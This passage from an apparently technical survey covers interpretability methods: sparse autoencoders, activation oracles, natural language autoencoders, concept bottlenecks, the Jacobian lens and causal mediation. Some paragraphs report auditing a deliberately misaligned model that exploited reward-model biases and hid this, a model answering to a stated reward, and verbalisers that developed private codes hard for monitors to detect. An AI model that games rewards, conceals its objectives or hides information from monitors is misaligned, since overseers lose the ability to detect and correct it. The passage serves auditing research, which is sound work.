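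$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which keeps most of them at zero on any one input. A common variant, Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so a dictionary of five features in the pentagon layer could give tennis and chess separate features.

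In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* applied this method to a one-layer transformer. Researchers have since built dictionaries with millions of features for much larger models. These features still need labels, and the procedures for labelling neurons also work on features, but they have the same weaknesses.

A transcoder, which imitates an MLP, has the same two parts. It takes the MLP's input as $x$, and its reconstruction term is $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. Each feature then links a pattern in the MLP's input to a part of its output, which is useful for tracing circuits. The coverage measurements below come from autoencoders, but transcoders probably have similar gaps because they also approximate their target with a few active features.

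### What the dictionaries leave out

No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector (15% to 72%, depending on the dictionary). This suggests that the dictionaries fail to learn whole groups of directions, some of which larger dictionaries learn.

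The other part of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, its features were harder to interpret, so this part probably contains fewer concepts that a bigger dictionary could capture. Leaving it out still increased the model's loss in proportion to its size, so an auditor who lists the active features on an input should also report the size of the error.

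A dictionary of features can have a small average error and still miss rare concepts, because they hardly affect the average. Suppose a feature for a rare concept would reduce the squared error by 0.5 on one token in a million. The average over all tokens would fall by 0.0000005. Splitting a common feature into two more precise ones might reduce the error by only 0.001 on each token where the feature is active, but if that is one token in a hundred, the average falls by 0.00001, or 20 times as much. The training objective therefore favours splitting common features over adding a first feature for a rare concept. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

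A dictionary can lack the concept an auditor needs most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training documents described a fictional study of biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. A dictionary trained on generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected the odd behaviours. Access to that dictionary didn't reliably help automated auditors find the cause. In earlier work, auditors had succeeded with a dictionary whose training text included the fictional study.

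A dictionary's features may cover less than their labels suggest. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

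The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose the activation vector on "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial L and one for lions. If each direction has its own feature, both features have an activation of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single "lion" feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favors leaving the L feature off, and anyone who uses that feature to find words starting with L will miss "lion". Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of absorption in their autoencoders, which they trained on MLP outputs, but they warn that the usual test may not work on such autoencoders. They don't measure how common absorption is elsewhere.

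### Different runs and random networks

Autoencoders trained on the same network can learn quite different dictionaries of features, which is evidence against the network having one true list of them. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data with different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. For one MLP of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each had 42% in common, and even across nine runs, around 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

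Some features that didn't recur had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a test where a model had to recognise texts that activate the feature. A single dictionary can therefore miss readable concepts that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more overlap between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The difference from Llama is probably partly due to dictionary size, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. The features that almost never reappeared tended to detect word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Masking these features harmed the model's predictions less than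 masking the stable ones, even when four times as many were masked.

The unstable features also covered much the same region of the representation in every run, even though the individual directions changed. Two maps can likewise show the same positions with differently named axes, one using north and east and the other northeast and northwest. In an audit, a missing feature is therefore only weak evidence of a missing concept. Gerasimov and colleagues combined features from many runs into a more stable dictionary without losing reconstruction quality, which seems a sensible precaution before treating a dictionary as an inventory of concepts.

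Even a perfect dictionary would be limited in what it could separate. Suppose that a layer encodes temperature along one direction. A ReLU feature activates on one side of a threshold, so no single feature can pick out mild weather. Two features together can, if one activates above 15 degrees and the other below 25. But no set of features that must all activate together can pick out "cold or hot, but not mild", because any feature that is active at both ends is also active in between. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result and conclude that feature splitting can't solve every case. An "or" label for two separate features would describe this concept, so the result limits one way of combining features more than dictionaries as a whole.

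A dictionary can look readable even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the two sets of dictionaries scored similarly on interpretability. This result is plausible because a random network still turns each word into a distinctive vector, and a feature that detects one word is easy to label correctly.

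In the trained models, though, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they remained tied to one or a few. A readability score shows that a label fits its feature, but not that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on a randomised copy of the network as a baseline. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a clear gap between trained and random networks, but only for one-layer models.

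### Models that answer questions about activations

A language model can describe an activation directly, without a fixed list of directions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of language models to answer questions such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" about another model's activations. The question comes with placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the method changes the vector $h$ at each placeholder to

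$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $v$ is the activation under study. The training set contained about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activation.

One test used models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. The word appears nowhere in the text, so this is fairly good evidence that the oracle got information from the activations.

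Many other tests are easier to pass without doing that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using questions such as which currency a country has. The best earlier method for verbalising Llama 3.1 8B's activations answered 64% correctly, and so did the same model given only the original text. For a second model, the text alone gave 68% and verbalisation gave 61%. When the verbaliser had learned facts that the network under study hadn't, it often answered from those facts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the network unless a model given only the text does worse.

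### Descriptions that have to reconstruct the activation

A question can also suggest its own answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented in May 2026, avoid questions. A verbaliser writes a few paragraphs about an activation, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the paragraphs alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study. They first train on texts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to guess what a model would be thinking about at each point. After that, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that give a small reconstruction error. The quality measure is the fraction of variance explained,

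$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this figure compares vectors and doesn't show whether the claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions by editing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse", passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", although the change worked only about half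 the time.

That edit could have just promoted the word "mouse". In another experiment, the model was told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't include any numbers it could have promoted. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, but the original behaviour was fragile and didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

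Other checks used independent evidence. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They probably would not have found this with a CAV, because nobody would have thought to collect the examples it requires.

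### Invented details

The same descriptions often contain false statements. For the Opus 4.6 version, judges found 64% of claims about a text's theme correct, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. For example, the description produced from a passage on Korean historical records refers to a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

Training on reconstruction does little to prevent this. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a released verbaliser for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims, which is a lower bound because the test misses many cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The results may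 be compatible, since replacing one Korean king with another leaves a hint that the text is about Korean history, while deleting the claim removes it.

The most worrying result comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which describes a verbaliser that started from deliberately false descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal version's share of plausible claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%. The false version likely scored so well because most of the explained variance comes from the paragraph about the final token, and even the false descriptions usually quoted that token correctly. A version trained on final paragraphs alone explained 67% of the variance. These experiments used a small model and little data, so the exact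 rates may not carry over to Claude.

A verbaliser and its reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic texts whose true content was known. He detected them using an independently trained reconstructor, which depended much less on the coded phrases than the original did (0.08 to 0.23, compared with 0.53 to 0.89) but still depended on true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But a false statement stays false when paraphrased, so that test could miss such a code.

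*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a description containing false claims can still help a monitor pick the right account out of several if its true claims are the ones that distinguish that account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a description's themes more than its details and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

Two recent methods reduce the amount of invented content. One of them, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to reconstruct the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered the gist in 59% of cases and details in 62%, against 45% and 53% for the best earlier method, but 28% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive. Because the model is trained to reproduce the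 input text, the method also reveals little about what the network added to it.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that a judge could verify, which made those claims substantially more accurate. They used it only near the end of training, because longer use made the descriptions vague. They also partly answered Li and colleagues' objection by finding that the descriptions brought out knowledge that asking the model didn't. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's age group, historical period or native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

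After the first 100 training steps, however, the descriptions became less informative about historical period and mathematical reasoning, even as reconstruction improved. Neither more training nor richer input made it easier to tell from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. A description of what an activation contains may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

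### Decisions forced through named concepts

All of these methods try to read a network after training, but researchers can also change the network itself. Dingeto added linear classifiers to a model during training so that chosen concepts would stay readable. With 64 chosen words in Pythia 160M, this increased the model's loss by only about 0.01. A separate probe could then tell a verbaliser's true claims about those words from its false ones much more reliably. The model could still base its outputs on anything else in the representation.

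A concept bottleneck model removes that freedom. Its first part, $g$, turns an input into scores for a list of named concepts, and its second part, $q$, makes the decision from the scores alone:

$$\hat{y} = q(g(x)).$$

A network that grades knee X-rays might score "narrowed joint space" and "bone spurs" and then use $q$ to combine the scores into a grade. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the grade changes. If $q$ is a weighted sum, its weights give the exact contribution of each score to the grade.

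These contributions are exact for the scores, but the scores may contain information that their names don't describe, which is called leakage. Suppose that "red wings" is true of two species of bird, and that $g$ gives 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other because their beaks differ. Both scores mean "yes", but $q$ can separate the species with a threshold of 0.9. The decision then depends on beak shape, even though the score is labeled "red wings". Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, whereas ten decimal scores have no such limit.

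How much a model leaks depends partly on training. If both parts learn together, they minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}\big(q(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where $c_j$ is the human annotation of concept $j$. With a small $\lambda$, the network gains by hiding useful information in the scores, especially if the list of concepts is too short for the task. Training $g$ first and freezing it removes that incentive, but $q$ can still exploit differences in how confident $g$ is. Training $q$ on the human annotations prevents it from learning this trick, because it sees only zeros and ones.

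A tester can look for leakage by rounding the scores to zero or one. If accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, the decision relied on information in the decimals, although some of that information may have been uncertainty about the concept rather than leakage. A more direct test is to take birds that all have red wings and train a probe to predict beak shape from the scores. If the probe does better than chance, the scores contain information about beak shape. Rounding doesn't prevent every leak, since $g$ could mark "red wings" wrongly on birds with a particular beak, so the tester should also compare the rounded scores with the annotations.

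A bottleneck with little leakage may be less accurate because the named concepts don't cover everything the task needs. The completeness score measures the same shortfall in an ordinary network. Some designs add a separate channel for unnamed information, and removing that channel shows how much the decisions depend on it. But a bottleneck model explains only its own decisions, so it doesn't help someone audit a network already in use.

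### Matching the unit to the audit

The choice of method often depends on how much compute it needs. Training an activation oracle took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B. The reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours. Its verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This helped reveal invented facts, which left traces across a whole passage, but it obscured secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

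An auditor with no specific suspicion could start with a dictionary or written descriptions, then collect examples of anything alarming and train a CAV to test it.

| Unit | Labelled examples | Training cost | Reconstruction error | Unexpected concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vector | A set for each concept | Very low: one linear classifier per concept | Not measured, since it covers one concept | Cannot find them |
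| Sparse autoencoder | None for training | Moderate to high: a wide network for each layer | Some remains even in large dictionaries | Finds them if they are common enough in its training text |
| Transcoder | None for training | Similar to a sparse autoencoder | Error in imitating the MLP's output | Probably the same limits as a sparse autoencoder |
| Activation oracle | About a million, many of them generated automatically | 10 to 90 processor-hours in the cases above | Not measured | Finds them only if a question leads to them |
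| Natural language autoencoder | None, but it needs model-written descriptions to start | 576 processor-hours in the case above, plus the first stage | 20% to 40% of the variance | Finds them, but often invents details |
| Concept bottleneck model | Annotations of every concept | A new network, or a new final part | Shows up as lost accuracy instead | Cannot name them, but may leak them through the scores |

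## Describing what a neuron adds to the output

Most labels, whether for neurons or for the features of a sparse autoencoder, describe the inputs that activate a unit. Such a label can be accurate without showing how the unit affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. An input-based label would be something like "business competition", and an output-based label would be "war". Only the two labels together suggest that the feature's role is to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

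An MLP neuron's output is in one respect easier to describe than its input. Countless inputs might make the neuron fire, but whenever it fires, it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream. The context determines the size and sign of that multiple. Shone and Dunlap therefore call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", after the vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Describing the neuron's output still requires translating $w_i$ into words.

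### Reading the vector as a list of words

At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the residual stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the same matrix to the vector of a single neuron:

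$$r_i = W_U\,w_i .$$

The vector $r_i$ holds a fixed score for every token. If nothing changed the neuron's contribution on its way to the output, an activation of $a_i$ would multiply the probability of token $v$ by $e^{a_i r_{i,v}}$, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. With a score of 0.5 and an activation of 4, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. Doubling the activation raises it to about 55 but doesn't change how the tokens rank by this factor, so the same list of top tokens works for every positive activation.

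In GPT-2, the list for one neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and the list for another included "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". To find out how typical such lists are, Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia articles. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. The patterns accounted for 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55.1% in WikiLM.

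People can find a pattern in almost any list of 30 words, so the comparison with random vectors matters more than these percentages. For random vectors with the same mean and variance, the figures were 16% and 22.7%. The true share for real neurons is probably higher than the students found, because many tokens are fragments or rare words and the students saw them without context. The work took 8.5 minutes per vector, so one person would need more than 5,000 hours to get through the roughly 36,000 vectors of this small GPT-2.

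Projecting the output of a whole MLP layer worked much worse. With punctuation and very common words excluded, patterns covered only 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 19.7% in WikiLM. A layer's output is the sum of thousands of contributions and is harder to interpret than its parts, which is a good reason to label neurons one at a time.

If a neuron's activation can be negative, a reader has to look at both the highest and lowest scores. Shone and Dunlap note that the Llama neuron that adds "John" has only negative activations when its gate (the factor that has gone through the nonlinearity) is open. It therefore promotes the tokens with the lowest scores in $r_i$. Someone who read only the highest scores would describe the tokens it suppresses.

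### Allowing for the later layers

Direct projection skips every layer between the neuron and the output. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and the token "river" takes its score from the first and "bank" from the second. A neuron that adds (1, 0) seems to promote "river" and have no effect on "bank". But if a later layer takes the first coordinate and adds twice its value to the second, the contribution reaches the output as (1, 2), and the neuron promotes "bank" more than "river".

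In July 2026, Anthropic presented a correction for this, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how a small change in each input of a function changes each of its outputs. Here the input is the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$, and the output is $z_{t'}$, the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts $x$:

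$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\;t\le t'}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial z_{t'}(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,t}(x)}.$$

A researcher reads a residual stream $h_\ell$ by ranking the tokens in

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where "norm" is the model's usual final rescaling. To read a neuron, one puts its vector $w_i$ in place of $h_\ell$, or $-w_i$ if its activation is negative. In the example above, $J_\ell$ would turn (1, 0) into (1, 2), and "bank" would come out on top. The rescaling removes the vector's length, so the resulting list gives the order of the words and not how hard the neuron pushes them.

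On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model uses the activation in that context. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency. Because the average includes later positions, a word can also rank highly when the model is likely to say it later rather than as the next token.

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which is direct projection applied to the residual stream. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens still gives readable words in earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't. The Anthropic researchers still found the logit lens quite useful. They had less success with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final predictions. When a prompt required unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to show the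 answer instead of those steps.

One of those prompts asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens readout went from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", although the model wrote none of these words. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. Swapping the "Soccer" direction in the residual stream for the "Rugby" direction changed its answer to rugby. Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. This is strong evidence that J-lens directions affect what the model says, but it is about directions in the whole residual stream, not any single neuron's vector.

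### What the lens cannot read

The lens has one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own unless the researcher uses an extended version. The lens is also informative only at certain depths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, puts this range at about 38–92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readouts are noisy, and later ones show only the word the model is about to produce. A meaningless list for a neuron in the first third of a model may therefore be due to the lens rather than the neuron.

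A more serious problem for coverage is that a model can use a concept that never appears in the readout. When Claude had to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" wasn't among the top words at any position. The word appeared only if Claude was asked when the events took place. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates that sparse combinations of J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. With that part suppressed, the model could still write fluently but performed poorly on more complex reasoning. A neuron that helps with grammar might affect only the remaining variation, and a reader of the word lists would then conclude that it does very little.

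The average can also misrepresent what happens on a particular input. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) states that an average Jacobian "has no reason to behave like any of its elements". For example, if the later layers rotate a neuron's vector 90 degrees to the left in half of all contexts and 90 degrees to the right in the other half, the vector keeps its full length in every context, but the two results cancel and the average effect is zero.

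An obvious remedy is to use the exact Jacobian for the given input. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tests this on three families of open models and warns that an exact Jacobian depends on everything else in the context, which adds noise to the readout. It is a better guide to what a small change does on that input, but it doesn't necessarily give a cleaner list of words.

Several groups have instead tried to improve the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that a small number of position pairs carry most of the influence, so averaging over all pairs mixes a few strong effects with a lot of noise. The R-lens changes the gradient computation. According to the documentation in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, it treats certain multiplying factors in the network, such as the normalisation scale, as constants during the backward pass. This leaves the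 model's activations unchanged and makes the early layers easier to read.

The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe, includes the R-lens's change and adds another. It groups a layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian $J_c$ to each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J_{++} = \sum_c \alpha_c J_c .$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, which they present as preliminary, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. But it is still a single linear map for each layer. If the left and right turns in the earlier example fell into separate clusters, equal weights would again give zero, and discarding one cluster would give the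 right answer in only half of all contexts.

The original J-lens may not suit small models. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens ranked correct answers higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers. Refitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result. In the first layer, the J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th. Anthropic had used many more prompts and a much larger model, so this is weak evidence against the lens on Claude, but it is a good reason to also try direct projection before trusting a J-lens label on another model.

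### Three objections to neurons

Researchers gave up on neurons for three main reasons: a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap re-examined all three by using the J-lens to read what neurons add to the residual stream. They then tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

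On the first objection, the "John" neuron shows why describing a neuron's output gives different information from describing its inputs. It fires on texts as unrelated as password cracking and scripture, but it adds the name "John" to the output in both cases. A reader could not tell from the input-based description what those texts have in common.

Shone and Dunlap report that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning, because a neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which could miss a second contribution that it can't express in words. A neuron with a constant vector may still have different roles in different texts, because later neurons may use that vector differently. Tigges and colleagues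 therefore sort a neuron's firings by the surrounding circuit.

The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If $w_i$ promotes "John" when its own neuron adds it, it should do much the same when a researcher adds it several layers higher or lower. This fits well with Anthropic's experience that the logit lens, which assumes all layers share the same coordinates, recovers much of what the J-lens does. It also makes labels easier to compare, since two neurons in different layers with similar vectors probably promote similar things.

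The third objection was partly right. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so it was still possible to interpret how the model stored it across them. Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.2 to the logit of the right answer, which leads its nearest rival by 5. Removing any one of them reduces the lead to 4.8 and leaves the answer unchanged. The model makes a mistake only after losing more than 25 of them. Effects of this size may help explain why Huang and colleagues found no task on which intervening on one neuron of GPT-2 XL changed the answer as expected from its label. They also mean that an accurate explanation of a recalled fact will often be a list of neurons, each with a small share.

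### Writing output descriptions automatically

Gur-Arieh and colleagues automated the description of what a unit, either a neuron or an autoencoder feature, adds to the output. They used two methods. VocabProj projects the unit's vector onto the vocabulary and gives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes a description. It needs one matrix multiplication and no example texts. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random prompts, fixes the unit's activation at a high value, and records which logits change most on average. GPT-4o mini then describes the 20 tokens at each end of this ranking. Because TokenChange alters the running model, it includes the effects of the later layers. But if a neuron's activation never exceeds 2 in ordinary text, forcing it to 20 may produce effects that the neuron never has in practice.

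They compared these with the usual method, which describes the inputs that activate a unit most, and scored all the descriptions in two ways. For the input score, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output score, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same for two random units. A judge model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description.

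On 2,560 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from the usual method passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. A meaningless description should pass about half the time, and one that is far too broad can pass easily, so even 85.6% is less impressive than it looks. The order was reversed on the output test. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with the usual descriptions, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange, where guessing would give 33%.

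Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both tests, beating the best single method by 6–10% for Gemma-2. Joining the separate descriptions, or giving the explainer model all the raw evidence, worked better than asking a model to merge the descriptions into one. That seems sensible, since "business competition" and "war" are answers to different questions, and a summary could easily lose the relation between them. A useful entry for a neuron would state what kinds of text activate it, with which sign, and which words it then promotes.

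Output descriptions can also help with features that seem to do nothing. Some autoencoder features never activate on a large collection of text, and researchers class them as dead. The usual method can't describe these features because it needs examples that activate them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based methods to find inputs that activated some dead features in Gemma-2.

### From a contribution to a decision

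An output description lists what a neuron promotes in general. To find out how far it favoured one answer over another on a particular input $x$, a researcher needs the activation on that input and a comparison between two tokens. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the estimated effect on the preference for token $u$ over token $v$ is

$$a_i(x)\,\big(W_U[u]-W_U[v]\big)\,J_\ell\,w_i ,$$

where $W_U[u]$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $u$. If a "years" neuron raises both "2024" and "2001" by 2, the difference is zero, even if the same neuron strongly favoured years over nouns.

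Even a large difference is only an estimate, because the Jacobian describes small changes and removing a strongly active neuron is a large one. On this input, a later neuron might counteract the contribution towards "John", and the average over 1,000 prompts might not show it. The neuron's contribution may also be too small to affect which word comes first, for example if "John" leads by 6 and the neuron accounts for only 0.3 of that. And the formula takes $a_i(x)$ as given, so it can't show whether the neuron fired because of the Gospel, the question mark or the word "author". Finding that out requires changing the input, measuring how the neuron's activation changes, and then checking whether that change alone alters the answer.

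## Testing whether a concept reaches the decision through a neuron

When changing one word in a prompt changes a language model's answer, the effect has to pass through the network's units to reach the output. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the effect passes through a given unit. Their method comes from causal inference, where a standard example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug affects the disease partly directly and partly through the aspirin. In a network, the changed word corresponds to the drug and a neuron to the aspirin. The experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

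### Total and indirect effects

One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these to 2.4% and 31.5%. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she" rose from about −2.0 to 2.6.

Write $y(x)$ for this preference on input $x$, and let $x'$ be the same input with only the concept changed. The total effect of the concept is

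$$\text{TE} = y(x') - y(x).$$

To find the indirect effect through neuron $i$, the experimenter runs the model on $x$ but gives that one neuron the activation it has on $x'$:

$$\text{IE}_i = y\big(x;\ a_i \leftarrow a_i(x')\big) - y(x).$$

This is the interchange intervention from the "years" example. The later layers recompute with the new value, while everything else still comes from $x$.

Suppose changing the concept moves the preference from −2.0 to 2.0, a total effect of 4.0. Swapping the neuron's activation moves it only to −1.8, an indirect effect of 0.2, and the model still gives its original answer. The neuron alone reproduces 0.2/4.0, or 5%, of the concept's effect.

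The other 95% doesn't have to be the part that bypasses the neuron. To measure that part, the experimenter runs the model on $x'$ while holding the neuron at its activation on $x$:

$$\text{DE}_i = y\big(x';\ a_i \leftarrow a_i(x)\big) - y(x).$$

This direct effect and the indirect effect add up to the total effect in a linear network, but they may not in a nonlinear one. If the direct effect here were 3.0, keeping the neuron at its original value would reduce the total effect by 1.0, although changing only the neuron adds just 0.2. The neuron's change would then matter more when other neurons had changed too. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two effects roughly added up to the total for gender bias.

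They also found that a tiny fraction of units could transmit as much of the effect as all of them together. Each unit was a single number in a layer's representation of the changed word, not an MLP neuron. Most of the strongest units were in the word embeddings and the first layer, which is not surprising, since the changed word enters the network through the embedding.

### Making matched inputs

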